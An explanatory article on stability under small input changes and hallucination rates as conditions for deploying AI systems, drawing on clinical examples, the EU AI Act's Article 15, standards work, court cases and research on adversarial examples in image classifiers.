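# Stability under small input changes and low hallucination rates as conditions for deploying AI systems

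## What the requirement is and the two failures it targets

A deployment requirement is a condition that a developer must show an AI system meets before anyone puts it into use. Two such conditions matter most for language models. The first is stability, which means that a small change to the input, such as a typo or a reworded sentence, should leave the answer as correct as it was. The second is a low rate of hallucination, which is content that a model presents as fact but that is false or unsupported by its source. A system with an excellent average score can still fail either condition.

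Suppose a hospital uses a language model to answer clinicians' questions about a patient's record. The record lists the blood-pressure drug amlodipine at 5 mg a day, and an older note mentions 10 mg, a dose the patient no longer takes. A doctor asks for the amlodipine dose, and the model answers 5 mg. A colleague asks the same question but types "amlodipne", and the model answers 10 mg. Later a nurse asks for a summary before surgery, and the model includes a penicillin allergy, although the record mentions no allergies.

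Stanford Medicine already uses an assistant like the one in this imaginary patient's case. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, ChatEHR, which had more than 3,400 active users and 150,000 sessions by July 2026, according to Shah Lab's *ChatEHR* page. Wrong doses and invented allergies also occur in practice. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of three commercial AI scribes, programs that draft a clinical note from a consultation. In one consultation, the clinician prescribed up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, but the note recorded a dose of 500 mg, half the prescribed amount. In a chest-pain consultation, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, but the note recorded a definite aspirin allergy, which could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin from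 someone having a heart attack. No typing error caused either mistake. Of the 565 notes audited, 31.3% contained at least one verified failure.

### How a generative model produces an answer

A language model is a generative model, which means it composes new text instead of choosing from a fixed list. It receives a prompt, here the doctor's question and the patient's record, as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for each possible next token. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete.

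Suppose that after "The patient takes amlodipine" the model assigns a probability of 0.93 to "5", the current dose, and 0.05 to "10", the old one. If clinicians ask the same question a thousand times, about fifty answers will give the old dose. Misspelling the drug's name splits it into different tokens, which shifts all the probabilities that follow. The shift is usually very small, but occasionally it is large enough to make "10" more likely than "5".

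Developers can reduce the randomness with a setting called temperature. At zero, the software always takes the most probable token, but the output can still vary. Rounding in the arithmetic can change which of two almost equally probable tokens ranks first, and so can the number of other requests the server is handling at that moment. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools. They ran every task five times, at temperature zero wherever the provider offered the setting, and found that agents able to solve a task often failed it on another run.

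A classifier picks one label from a set that its developers fixed in advance. For instance, a model that reads X-rays for fractures computes a probability for "fracture" and one for "no fracture" and returns the more likely label. The review *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* makes a similar distinction for hospital laboratories, between conventional models with predefined outputs and language models whose answers may vary with the prompt, the configuration and the context. A tester can check whether a classifier is stable by changing the input slightly and seeing whether the label changes. Comparing the wording is not enough for generated text, because two answers can be worded differently and mean the same thing, as "5 mg once a day" and "five milligrams daily" do. Formal definitions of stability therefore differ for the two kinds of system.

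### The basic terms

A perturbation is a small change to an input. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) gives clinical examples, such as misspelling "diabetes" as "diabetees" or writing "5 mg" as "five mg". Both are meaning-preserving perturbations because the correct answer stays the same. Changing "5 mg" to "50 mg" adds only one character, but it changes the correct answer, so a model should not ignore it. Some typing errors are ambiguous even to a pharmacist. For example, "hydralyzine" could stand for hydralazine, which lowers blood pressure, or hydroxyzine, which relieves itching, and the best response may be to ask which drug the doctor meant.

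Stability means giving an equally correct answer when the input changes slightly. The assistant that answers 5 mg to "amlodipine" and 10 mg to "amlodipne" lacks it. Robustness is a broader term that also covers faults, attacks and unfamiliar conditions. How much typing errors matter depends on the system. Alkaeed cites earlier tests in which GPT-4's score held steady after three character-level errors. Roy Choudhury, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models*, found a larger effect in a system that queries a table of 159 cancer-trial records. Lower case, brand names and abbreviations changed its accuracy by between −0.3 and +1.3 percentage points, while typing errors in a clinical term lowered it by 5.9 points. Software that looks names up in a database is particularly vulnerable to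 typing errors, because a name spelt differently from the stored one may match no record.

If a model's answer changes after a typing error in the prompt, the error may not be the cause, because the same prompt can yield different answers. A tester has to run both versions of the question repeatedly and compare how often each gets a correct answer.

The term "hallucination" has a longer and less consistent history. *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues, 2018) applied it to translations with no connection to the source text. Later researchers extended it to false statements of almost any kind. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) aims to make usage consistent by making the reference explicit. Under its definition, an answer contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false according to a named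 reference, with a rule for which source prevails when sources conflict. In the paper's example, a passage states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and a model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. The reply contradicts the passage but is right about the world, so whether it is a hallucination depends on the reference.

For the hospital assistant, the reference is the patient's record. The invented penicillin allergy counts as a hallucination even if the patient turns out to have one, because nothing in the record supported it. This definition is slightly broader than Liu and colleagues', which excludes claims whose truth is unknown. Shah and colleagues used the word even more narrowly, calling a statement without support in the record a hallucination and one that contradicts the record an inaccuracy. Using an automated fact-checking method on 719 ChatEHR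 summaries from late 2025, they estimated an average of 0.73 hallucinations and 1.60 inaccuracies per summary. Under the broader definition, both count as hallucinations, for an estimated average of 2.33 per summary.

Other researchers define hallucination relative to the model's training data. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) argue in *HalluLens* that a false answer consistent with that data is a factual error, not a hallucination. This distinction helps researchers who are looking for causes, but it is of little use to a hospital, because staff usually cannot inspect the training data and the patient suffers the same harm either way.

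Abstention is declining to answer, or saying "I don't know". The assistant abstains if it replies that it cannot find an allergy list, but replying that the patient has no allergies is a claim, which may be false.

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are correct. If the assistant attaches 80% confidence to 200 dose answers, about 160 of them should be correct. If only 120 are, it is overconfident. Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, but on one of their two benchmarks, the models' confidence distinguished successes from failures no better than before.

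### Why average accuracy hides both failures

Suppose the hospital tests its assistant on 1,000 dose questions, once with correct spelling and once with a typing error in each, and it scores 95% both times. The matching scores don't show whether the typing errors affected the answers. The same 50 questions may have failed in both rounds, in which case the spelling made no difference. But if the two sets of 50 don't overlap, then for 100 questions, whether a doctor gets the right answer depends on whether the question contains a typing error.

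Accuracy obscures hallucination differently, because it counts a wrong answer the same as an "I don't know". Bang and colleagues tested 13 models on 5,000 short questions generated from Wikipedia. Two small models from 2024, Claude 3 Haiku and Mistral 7B, answered almost the same share correctly, 17.7% and 17.3%. But Claude 3 Haiku declined to answer 64% of the questions and Mistral 7B only 8%, so about 19% of Claude 3 Haiku's responses were wrong answers, compared with 75% of Mistral 7B's.

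A test of whether the system answered the question can also miss false information the system added. The nurse's summary might list every current drug correctly and still include the false allergy. Averaging also gives a trivial error the same weight as a dangerous one.

A system can also have either stability or correctness without the other. The table illustrates each combination with the hospital assistant and includes a real counterpart from a study of medical triage.

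| | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|
| Usually right | Reports 5 mg whether or not the doctor misspells the drug. In triage: physicians | Reports 5 mg for the correct spelling and 10 mg for the misspelling. In triage: GPT-4o |
| Often wrong | Reports the same false penicillin allergy however the nurse words the request. In triage: MedGemma-27B | Invents a penicillin allergy under one wording and a latex allergy under another. In triage: DeepSeek-R1-32B |

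The triage results come from *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Five models and ten physicians judged whether a patient could manage at home, needed an in-person visit, or needed a test or referral. The researchers then changed the patient's gender or the tone of the description. Wrong answers here are errors of clinical judgement, not hallucinations, and "often wrong" means less accurate than the other models. GPT-4o matched the physicians' majority view in 91.7% of the original cases, slightly more than individual physicians did (90.5%), but its accuracy fell 10 points when the description became more emotional or colloquial. MedGemma-27B, a medical model, had the lowest accuracy of the five but never lost more than 3.6 points. DeepSeek-R1-32B had low accuracy on the original cases and lost more than 12 points under every change.

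A more emotional description might reasonably change a doctor's advice, so Gourabathina and colleagues repeated the comparison on cases where the physicians' majority recommendation had stayed the same. DeepSeek-R1-32B's accuracy still fell by 14.2 points on average across the four kinds of change, but GPT-4o's fell by only 3.6, so the evidence that GPT-4o is unstable is weaker. The physicians' accuracy changed by 0.8 points, but a small change was likely because the cases were selected for having the same majority recommendation.

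All five models are now old. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, the latest from mid-2026, and found that the newest generally handle paraphrased instructions somewhat better, but that differences between models remain large.

### The five parts of a requirement

A testable requirement specifies five things: the property measured, the set of inputs, the threshold, the statistical confidence, and what happens if the system fails. A rule that an assistant "must be reliable" is too vague to test. For the hospital assistant, testers might take dose questions from the hospital's own clinicians and ask each with and without a typing error. They would have to show with 95% confidence that the error turns the answer from right to wrong for fewer than 1% of questions. If the assistant failed, it would display the medication list and leave dose questions unanswered.

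The sections below start with the legal duties and then follow these parts. They cover the property and the inputs, first for stability and then for hallucination, with the methods for improving each, and then the threshold, the confidence and the response to failure.

The requirement must say how to count the property it names. Fox and colleagues gave the same model the same candidate errors from the scribes' notes under two review instructions. The model confirmed 9.3% of them as errors under the strict instruction and 79.0% under the lenient one. Depending on the standard, 28% to 97% of the sampled notes contained a failure. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) accordingly recommends attaching a versioned description of the measurement method to every reported incident rate. For hallucination rates, that description must also state the denominator.

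Test results can depend as much on the choice of inputs as on the choice of system. Roy Choudhury and colleagues' system completed all 140 tasks written to resemble clinicians' questions, but gave an exactly matching answer to 58.9% of 1,500 harder questions about the same table. At Stanford, Shah and colleagues concluded that no set of benchmarks could cover everything users would ask, so they also analysed logs of real use after launch.

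Thresholds should depend on who checks the output. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent with a 90% success rate may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system. In *New Paper*, an essay on the same research, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that autonomous work in high-stakes settings needs 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before unpredictable failures stop mattering. A maximum hallucination rate also needs to be paired with a minimum coverage, the share of questions the system answers, because an assistant that always abstains never hallucinates but is useless.

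Statistical confidence concerns how much a finite test can prove. For a score of 140 out of 140, Roy Choudhury and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval of 97.3% to 100%, so the result is still compatible with a true failure rate of 2.7%. At that rate, the 150,000 sessions that ChatEHR had reached by July 2026 would include about 4,000 sessions with a failure.

The requirement must also cover what happens when a system fails. A failed test can block a launch or confine the system to the tasks it passed, but a system that passes will still make errors, and the requirement has to provide for those too. *Computational Approaches to Penicillin Allergy De-labelling* requires two safeguards before a model's summary may alter an allergy entry. Each statement must be tied to a source that exists and supports it, which is called grounding, and a clinician must give explicit approval. Stanford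 trains ChatEHR's users to verify answers before relying on them, and reruns the tests for its automated tasks whenever the underlying model changes. Human checking is a common last safeguard, but it is uncertain how well it works. Fox and colleagues expect that a busy clinician would easily miss a fluent fabrication, such as a precise but fictitious date, though they did not measure what clinicians catch. A hospital that relies on its staff to catch the remaining errors also needs to test how well they do so.

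## What laws and standards demand before deployment

The European Union has the most explicit legal requirement of this kind. Article 15 of its AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) requires providers (companies that develop an AI system or sell it under their own name) to give every "high-risk" system an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness before it reaches the market. The article sets no numerical threshold and will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

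### Article 15, paragraph by paragraph

Article 15(1) of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) point out in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that the Act leaves key terms in this requirement undefined. Recital 74, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, ties the appropriate level to the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. The level is therefore higher for a hospital assistant than for a tool that sorts post, and it can rise as competing systems improve.

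Paragraph 2 imposes nothing on providers. It tells the European Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, together with metrology institutes and similar bodies.

Under paragraph 3, the provider must declare the system's accuracy levels and the metrics behind them in the instructions for use. Article 13 requires the instructions to cover robustness and foreseeable circumstances that could affect performance as well. A provider could declare that the hospital assistant answers 95% of dose questions correctly, but that average can hide both hallucinations and instability under small input changes.

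Paragraph 4 comes closest to requiring stability. High-risk systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, particularly those arising from interaction with people or other systems. Providers may achieve this through redundancy, such as a backup or a fail-safe plan. Recital 75, which Spain's AI supervisory agency quotes in its robustness guide (AESIA, 2025), mentions mechanisms that safely interrupt a system when it leaves predetermined boundaries. For a language model, the nearest equivalent is declining to answer. Paragraph 4 also requires providers of systems that keep learning after launch to guard against biased outputs feeding back into later inputs.

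Paragraph 5 requires systems to be resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their outputs or performance. This includes, where appropriate, measures against poisoned training data and "adversarial examples", which are inputs designed to make a model err. Nolte and colleagues interpret the robustness requirement in paragraph 4 as covering accidental disturbances and the cybersecurity requirement in paragraph 5 as covering deliberate ones.

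Article 9 of the EU AI Act, on risk management, requires providers to test a high-risk system before launch against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. Providers choose these metrics and numerical thresholds themselves, before testing.

### Where the two failures fit

A doctor who types "amlodipne" has made an error while interacting with the system, so paragraph 4 easily covers this case. It less clearly covers a reworded question, which contains no error. If two wordings of the same question produce different doses, a lawyer could call that an inconsistency within the system. Paragraph 1 also requires consistent performance, although this seems to refer mainly to performance over time.

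Paragraph 5 applies if somebody chose the wording to make the model fail. The draft standard for that paragraph, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence – Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), defines an adversarial example as an input with a small perturbation that causes significantly different and unwanted behaviour. Intent is not part of the definition, so the misspelling "amlodipne" would satisfy it. But the draft as a whole deals with attacks, and a provider who tested only for these could miss the typing errors clinicians make every day.

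The Act does not contain the word "hallucination". Accuracy is the most natural term for it, since a false dose is a wrong output under any sensible metric. An invented allergy in an otherwise correct summary lowers the declared accuracy only if the provider's metric counts unsupported statements. Hallucinations could also fall under "errors" within the system in paragraph 4, or under recital 75's broad wording on harmful or otherwise undesirable behaviour. They probably do not count as "model flaws", which paragraph 5 lists among the vulnerabilities, because the draft cybersecurity standard defines a model flaw as a weakness that someone exploits.

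Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Hallucination is a foreseeable risk in a medical assistant built on a language model. Article 9 can therefore be read as already requiring the provider to set its own maximum hallucination rate, though no court has confirmed this reading.

### Which systems, and from when

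High-risk systems fall into two groups. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, including recruitment, credit scoring and the triage of emergency patients. Annex I lists EU product laws. An AI system is high-risk under this annex if it is a product covered by those laws, or a safety component of one, and the product needs third-party assessment. The hospital assistant belongs to the Annex I group if it counts as a medical device that needs such an assessment. Software that only retrieves text from a record may not count. A general chatbot is normally in neither group, and neither is a lawyer's research tool, because the Annex III entry on justice concerns AI for courts and dispute resolution.

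The language model inside a product falls under separate rules. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers of these models must assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure and evaluate it, including through adversarial testing. These duties have applied since August 2025, but they set no minimum level of accuracy or robustness. A model could therefore hallucinate often in everyday use without its provider breaching Article 55, unless the errors amounted to a systemic risk. A company that turns the model into a high-risk product must ensure that the finished system meets Article 15, usually without access to the model's training data.

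Article 15 was due to apply from 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for Annex I systems. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a regulation of 8 July 2026, moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The EU explains in the preamble that standards and national authorities were late, and that keeping the original dates risked a significant and unjustified rise in costs.

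The postponement matters more than its length suggests, because a system already on the market when the new date arrives has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. If one unit is sold before that date, later units of the same type and model are also exempt as long as the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Developers of AI products often replace the underlying language model, so how long the exemption lasts in practice will depend on whether authorities treat such a replacement as a significant design change.

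The omnibus also allows the Commission to limit Articles 9 to 15 for products already covered by safety laws that protect people equally well. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which products and which duties. A maker of medical software may therefore learn only a year before its compliance deadline how much of Article 15 it must follow.

### The missing standards

EU product laws usually state a general duty and leave the technical detail to harmonised standards. Once the European Commission has cited such a standard in the Official Journal, authorities presume that a system whose provider follows it meets the corresponding legal duty (the "presumption of conformity"). The Commission's *General FAQ* lists accuracy and robustness among the subjects on which the Commission has requested standards from CEN and CENELEC, the European standards organisations. Neither subject had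 a finished standard in late 2026.

| Subject | Document | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Published in July 2026; a harmonised standard since 14 October 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Draft out for comment since May 2026; publication planned for January 2027 |
| Accuracy | EN 18229-4 | In preparation; German project opened on 4 August 2026 |
| Robustness | EN 18229-5 | In preparation; German project opened on 4 August 2026 |

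CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents the quality-management standard as the first to support the EU AI Act, and Digital Policy Alert records the Commission decision that gave it legal effect. The standard specifies how a provider should organise its work, so a company could follow it fully and still not know how stable its assistant must be.

The standards for accuracy and robustness fell behind partly because the committee rearranged its work. In December 2025, AESIA still expected a single document, prEN 18229-2, to cover both subjects. By July 2026, that number had been given to a draft on transparency, according to Luxembourg's standards portal (Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization*, 2026). In August, the German standards body DIN opened separate projects for accuracy and robustness. CEN and CENELEC had adopted exceptional measures in October 2025, including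 a small expert group to finish the six most delayed drafts. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) gave the end of 2026 as the target, which now looks unachievable for these two subjects.

Finished standards will probably not contain a universal number either. In its 2024 brief *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) considers that standards may be unable to prescribe accuracy metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system, and should instead tell providers how to choose them and show that the choice is appropriate. The planned accuracy standard is not specific to any sector, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*. More detailed help for language models may come from two international projects, on evaluating natural-language systems and on the quality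 of generative AI's output, which Portail Qualité lists as under development.

### Documents that define stability more exactly

The international series ISO/IEC 24029 covers the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) – Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021), gives an overview. Part 2 (2023) covers formal methods, which prove properties mathematically, and the draft of Part 3 covers statistical methods, which sample a wide range of inputs. Part 2 treats stability as the extent to which a network's output stays the same while its inputs vary over a specified domain. A tester can check whether the output varies by less than a chosen limit within that domain, or search for the largest domain in which it remains stable.

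AESIA's guide, which is not legally binding, defines both stability and sensitivity. Sensitivity is the degree to which the output may vary when the input changes, usually with a numerical limit. The guide's example is an AI-controlled insulin pump, whose dose must stay within the manufacturer's recommended range however the readings fluctuate. For images, a tester might require a classifier that recognises a car to still recognise it when the picture is rotated by 5 degrees.

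The guide also gives a text example, a system that detects false reports. Testers select equal numbers of true and false reports and generate variants of each by randomly replacing 5% of the words with others from a broad Spanish vocabulary. The test checks whether individual words can change the classification, since treating a true complaint as false could deprive a victim of help. Random replacement is a crude method, though, because it can change a report's meaning. Replacing "stole" with "returned" should change the classification, so testers would have to remove such variants before they could treat the remaining changes in classification as instability.

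Aviation guidance defines stability more mathematically. The second issue of *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*, a concept paper published in 2024 by the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, separates the stability of the learning algorithm from that of the trained model. The algorithm should produce a similar model when the training data change slightly. For the trained model, whenever two inputs x and x′ differ by less than δ, the outputs f(x) and f(x′) must differ by less than ε. An applicant has to verify this across the system's full range of intended operating conditions, and separately test how the model performs under adverse conditions.

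EASA's definition shows that a provider has to specify a distance between inputs, a distance between outputs, and a limit for each. The applicant still has to justify the values of those limits, δ and ε. The distances have an obvious meaning for sensor readings but not for questions in English, where "5 mg" is closer in spelling to "50 mg" than to "five milligrams". Article 15 does not apply directly to aviation systems. Instead, the omnibus requires the Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules on AI safety components.

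### What US bodies ask for

The United States has no federal counterpart to Article 15. The best-known voluntary guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), treats being valid and reliable as the basis of trustworthy AI. It defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions. NIST's 2024 supplement for generative AI covers hallucination under the name "confabulation", which it describes as confidently stated but false content. Its suggestions for developers include verifying the sources and citations in a system's output before deployment and during use. The voluntary American text is more specific about hallucination than the binding European one, but it sets no maximum rate.

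NIST has also drafted AI 800-2, a guide to running automated benchmark tests on language models. Researchers at Princeton responded with *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which draws on an earlier round of agent tests by Rabanser and colleagues, with 14 models and more than 500 benchmark runs. They object that the draft treats repeated trials mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They want NIST to make repeated trials a basic part of the protocol and to recommend systematic rewording of prompts. They also note that the draft leaves out calibration.

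The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has more power, because most medical devices of moderate or high risk need its authorisation before sale. In January 2025 it issued draft guidance on what developers of AI-enabled devices should submit. The draft recommends validating devices on data that represent the intended patients and reporting results for relevant subgroups, with a measure of uncertainty. It sets no general accuracy threshold. Reviewers judge the evidence against the device's intended use, often by comparing the device with one already on the market. US law also exempts some software that supports clinicians' decisions from device regulation, provided clinicians can independently review the basis for each recommendation. An assistant that shows a doctor the passage behind every answer has a better claim to that exemption than one that gives only the answer, so grounding answers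 in sources can affect whether the FDA reviews a product.

### Liability as a second source of pressure

Courts can penalise the use of a false output even if no one has agreed on an acceptable error rate. The clearest examples involve lawyers. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented and stood by the citations when challenged. The judge saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held that lawyers must ensure their filings are accurate.

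Later courts have gone further. In *Ayinde* (2025), the High Court in London considered two cases together. In one, 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist. The court referred lawyers to their regulators and warned that placing false material before a court can amount to contempt. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama concluded that fines were not deterring false citations and removed three lawyers from the case. These sanctions fall on the user who failed to check, so they pressure developers only indirectly, through customers who want a safer product.

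A business that puts a chatbot in front of its customers faces more legal risk. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Search companies face a related problem with generated summaries such as Google's AI Overviews, the subject of a Munich court's 2026 ruling. A summary is new text composed by the company's own system, so the company has a weaker case for calling itself a mere intermediary than when it lists links to other people's statements.

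Developers have also won in court. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court dismissed a radio host's defamation claim over ChatGPT's false allegation that he had embezzled money. The journalist who received the allegation had not believed it, and OpenAI had warned users about errors. The court also declined to find OpenAI negligent merely because its model could make mistakes, regardless of the steps the company had taken to reduce them. An accepted maximum error rate would have given the court a standard for judging those steps.

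The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) will tie liability more closely to safety rules. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove damage, a defect and a causal link, but not negligence. Courts must presume a defect if the claimant shows that the product breached a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent that kind of harm. Once Article 15 of the AI Act applies, a patient injured because a typing error led an AI assistant to give the wrong dose could argue that the assistant was not "as resilient as possible". That phrase is vague, which would make a breach hard to prove as well as compliance.

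### Whether the law should set numbers

One argument for leaving numerical limits out of the statute is that robustness depends on the use. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) argues that it varies with which aspect of performance has to stay stable, which perturbations the system must withstand, and where people use it, so it is not a fixed property of a system. A 1% limit on answers that a typing error turns from right to wrong might be too lax for drug doses and needlessly strict for a tool that suggests meeting times. A statutory limit would also be difficult to update as models improve, and developers might optimise for the one metric it covered.

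The opposing argument is that a developer cannot tell whether "appropriate" means one wrong dose in a hundred or one in a million, and faces fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for guessing wrong. Two national authorities could also judge the same system differently. The European Union acknowledges this risk in the omnibus and says timely guidance and standards can reduce it. *Lost in Vagueness* defends the role of context but finds the planned standards too general to give providers the technical options they need. It proposes layered standards, with general rules that apply everywhere and more specific documents that adapt them to particular settings.

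That proposal is more convincing than setting a single legal number or leaving it unspecified, as happens now, because most of the uncertainty comes from having no agreed way to choose a number. Self-assessment makes this gap more serious. Among the Annex III uses, only biometric systems currently involve an outside assessment body. The provider of a recruitment or credit-scoring tool selects the metric, sets the threshold, runs the test and declares that its own system has passed. A standard could leave the threshold open but require the provider to publish the test inputs, the denominator of every error rate and the reasons for the threshold, so that a hospital or a regulator could challenge it.

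## How stability is defined and proved for classifiers

Researchers precisely defined stability for image classifiers years before chatbots came into wide use. The work began with a surprising discovery in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013). The researchers took photographs that the classifier AlexNet labelled correctly and had a computer search for the smallest pixel change that would produce a different label. The search succeeded for every image they tried, and the changes were hard to see. In one set of altered photographs, AlexNet labelled every picture an ostrich. The researchers named such inputs adversarial examples.

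Random noise did far less damage than deliberately chosen changes. On handwritten digits, about half the images were still classified correctly under noise so heavy that people could hardly read them, while deliberate changes about a sixteenth as large brought accuracy to zero. Many of the altered images also made other networks fail, including networks trained on entirely different pictures, so the weakness did not come from one badly trained model. According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), Biggio and colleagues independently found the same weakness while studying how attackers could evade classifiers.

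A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed that adversarial examples arise because many tiny changes to an input can add up to a large change in the output. Suppose a linear classifier checks X-rays with 10,000 pixels for fractures. It multiplies each pixel's brightness (from 0 to 1) by a weight of either +0.1 or −0.1, adds up the results, and reports a fracture if the total is above zero. An attacker brightens each pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and darkens each pixel with a negative weight by 0.01. Each change adds 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 to the score, so together they add 10. An image that scored −4, "no fracture", now scores 6, although no pixel's brightness has changed by more than three of the 255 steps between black and white. If each pixel were brightened or darkened by 0.01 at random, most of the changes would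 cancel and the score would typically move by only about 0.1, so a test with random noise would miss the problem.

Goodfellow and colleagues used the same idea to attack deep networks quickly. Their fast gradient sign method calculates whether brightening each pixel would raise or lower the network's error, then changes every pixel by the same small amount in the direction that raises it. One network misclassified 89.4% of the digits they altered this way, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. Adding such examples to the training data cut the error rate to 17.9%. Adding random noise of the same size to the training images barely helped.

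The explanation is less well supported than the attack itself, because it assumes that a deep network behaves almost linearly near any given image. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption and found that the path from an image to its adversarial version crosses many separate linear pieces. Theorists were still studying the cause of adversarial examples in 2026, for example in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

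### Local robustness and the choice of distance

The definition that came out of this research is called local robustness. A classifier f is robust at an input x, within a distance ε, if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ whose distance from x is at most ε.

This definition resembles EASA's for aviation, but here ε is the limit on the change in the input, which EASA calls δ. The output needs no such limit, because two labels are either the same or different.

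Local robustness is defined for a single input. Any classifier with two labels has a boundary between them, and a small change can always alter the label of an image next to that boundary. Developers therefore report robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and keeps labelling the same way under any change of size up to ε.

The definition also depends on how one measures distance. Most research on images uses one of two measures. The max norm (L∞) is the largest change to any single pixel value. The Euclidean norm (L2) is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The attack on the 10,000-pixel X-ray has a max norm of 0.01 and a Euclidean norm of 1. The same Euclidean distance can look very different from one image to the next. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) illustrate this in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, where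 a distance of 1 is enough to turn one pixel from black to white or to shift 1,000 pixels by 8 brightness steps each.

Neither norm matches human perception well. Shifting an X-ray sideways by one pixel changes nearly every value in it, so the measured distance is large, but a radiologist would not notice the shift. Researchers use these norms mainly because they are easy to calculate with.

### Adversarial training and its cost

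Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned the idea of training on adversarial examples into a single optimisation problem:

minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for a training image, y for its correct label and L for the loss, which measures how wrong the network's output is. The change δ can be any change to the image within the chosen distance ε. The inner maximum is the highest loss an attacker can cause with a permitted change. The developer solves the outer minimum by finding weights that keep this worst-case loss low.

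Training alternates between altering the images and adjusting the weights. For each image, the software starts from a random point within ε of the original, takes several small steps that increase the loss, and returns to the permitted region whenever a step leaves it. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered image. Mądry and colleagues used seven such steps per image on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes, and let each pixel value change by up to 8/255.

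The resulting network labelled 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same design after ordinary training. Its accuracy was 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under a seven-step attack and 45.8% under a twenty-step attack. Small networks trained against the strong attack gave every image the same label.

Accuracy under attack has improved greatly since then. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests models with AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the leading CIFAR-10 model reaches 93.6% accuracy on unaltered images and 75.3% under attack, again with changes of up to 8/255. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the corresponding figures for the leading model are 78.8% and 62.1%, with changes of up to 4/255. Progress on the leaderboard has slowed, though. When Bunzel analysed it in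 July 2026, its newest model dated from 2024.

Bunzel mainly examines how much accuracy models lose when they are made robust in this way. Papers on adversarial training usually report a model's accuracy with and without an attack, but not the accuracy of an undefended model. He compared 186 models from the leaderboard with ordinary ones. The CIFAR-10 leader is 5.9 percentage points less accurate than the best ordinary classifier, and the ImageNet leader is 12.2 points less accurate. This is partly because the best ordinary classifiers have newer designs or more training data. When Bunzel compared robust models only with ordinary networks of the same design, the robust models were still 4 to 14 points less accurate on average, depending on the benchmark.

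Researchers disagree about whether robustness must reduce accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2019 that some conflict between the two is inherent, while Pang and colleagues suggested in 2022 that a better definition of robustness could reconcile them. Bunzel's data fit a middle position. The accuracy gap between robust and ordinary networks has narrowed over time, and two robust models scored 0.4 points higher than the ordinary networks he matched them with, but such cases are rare.

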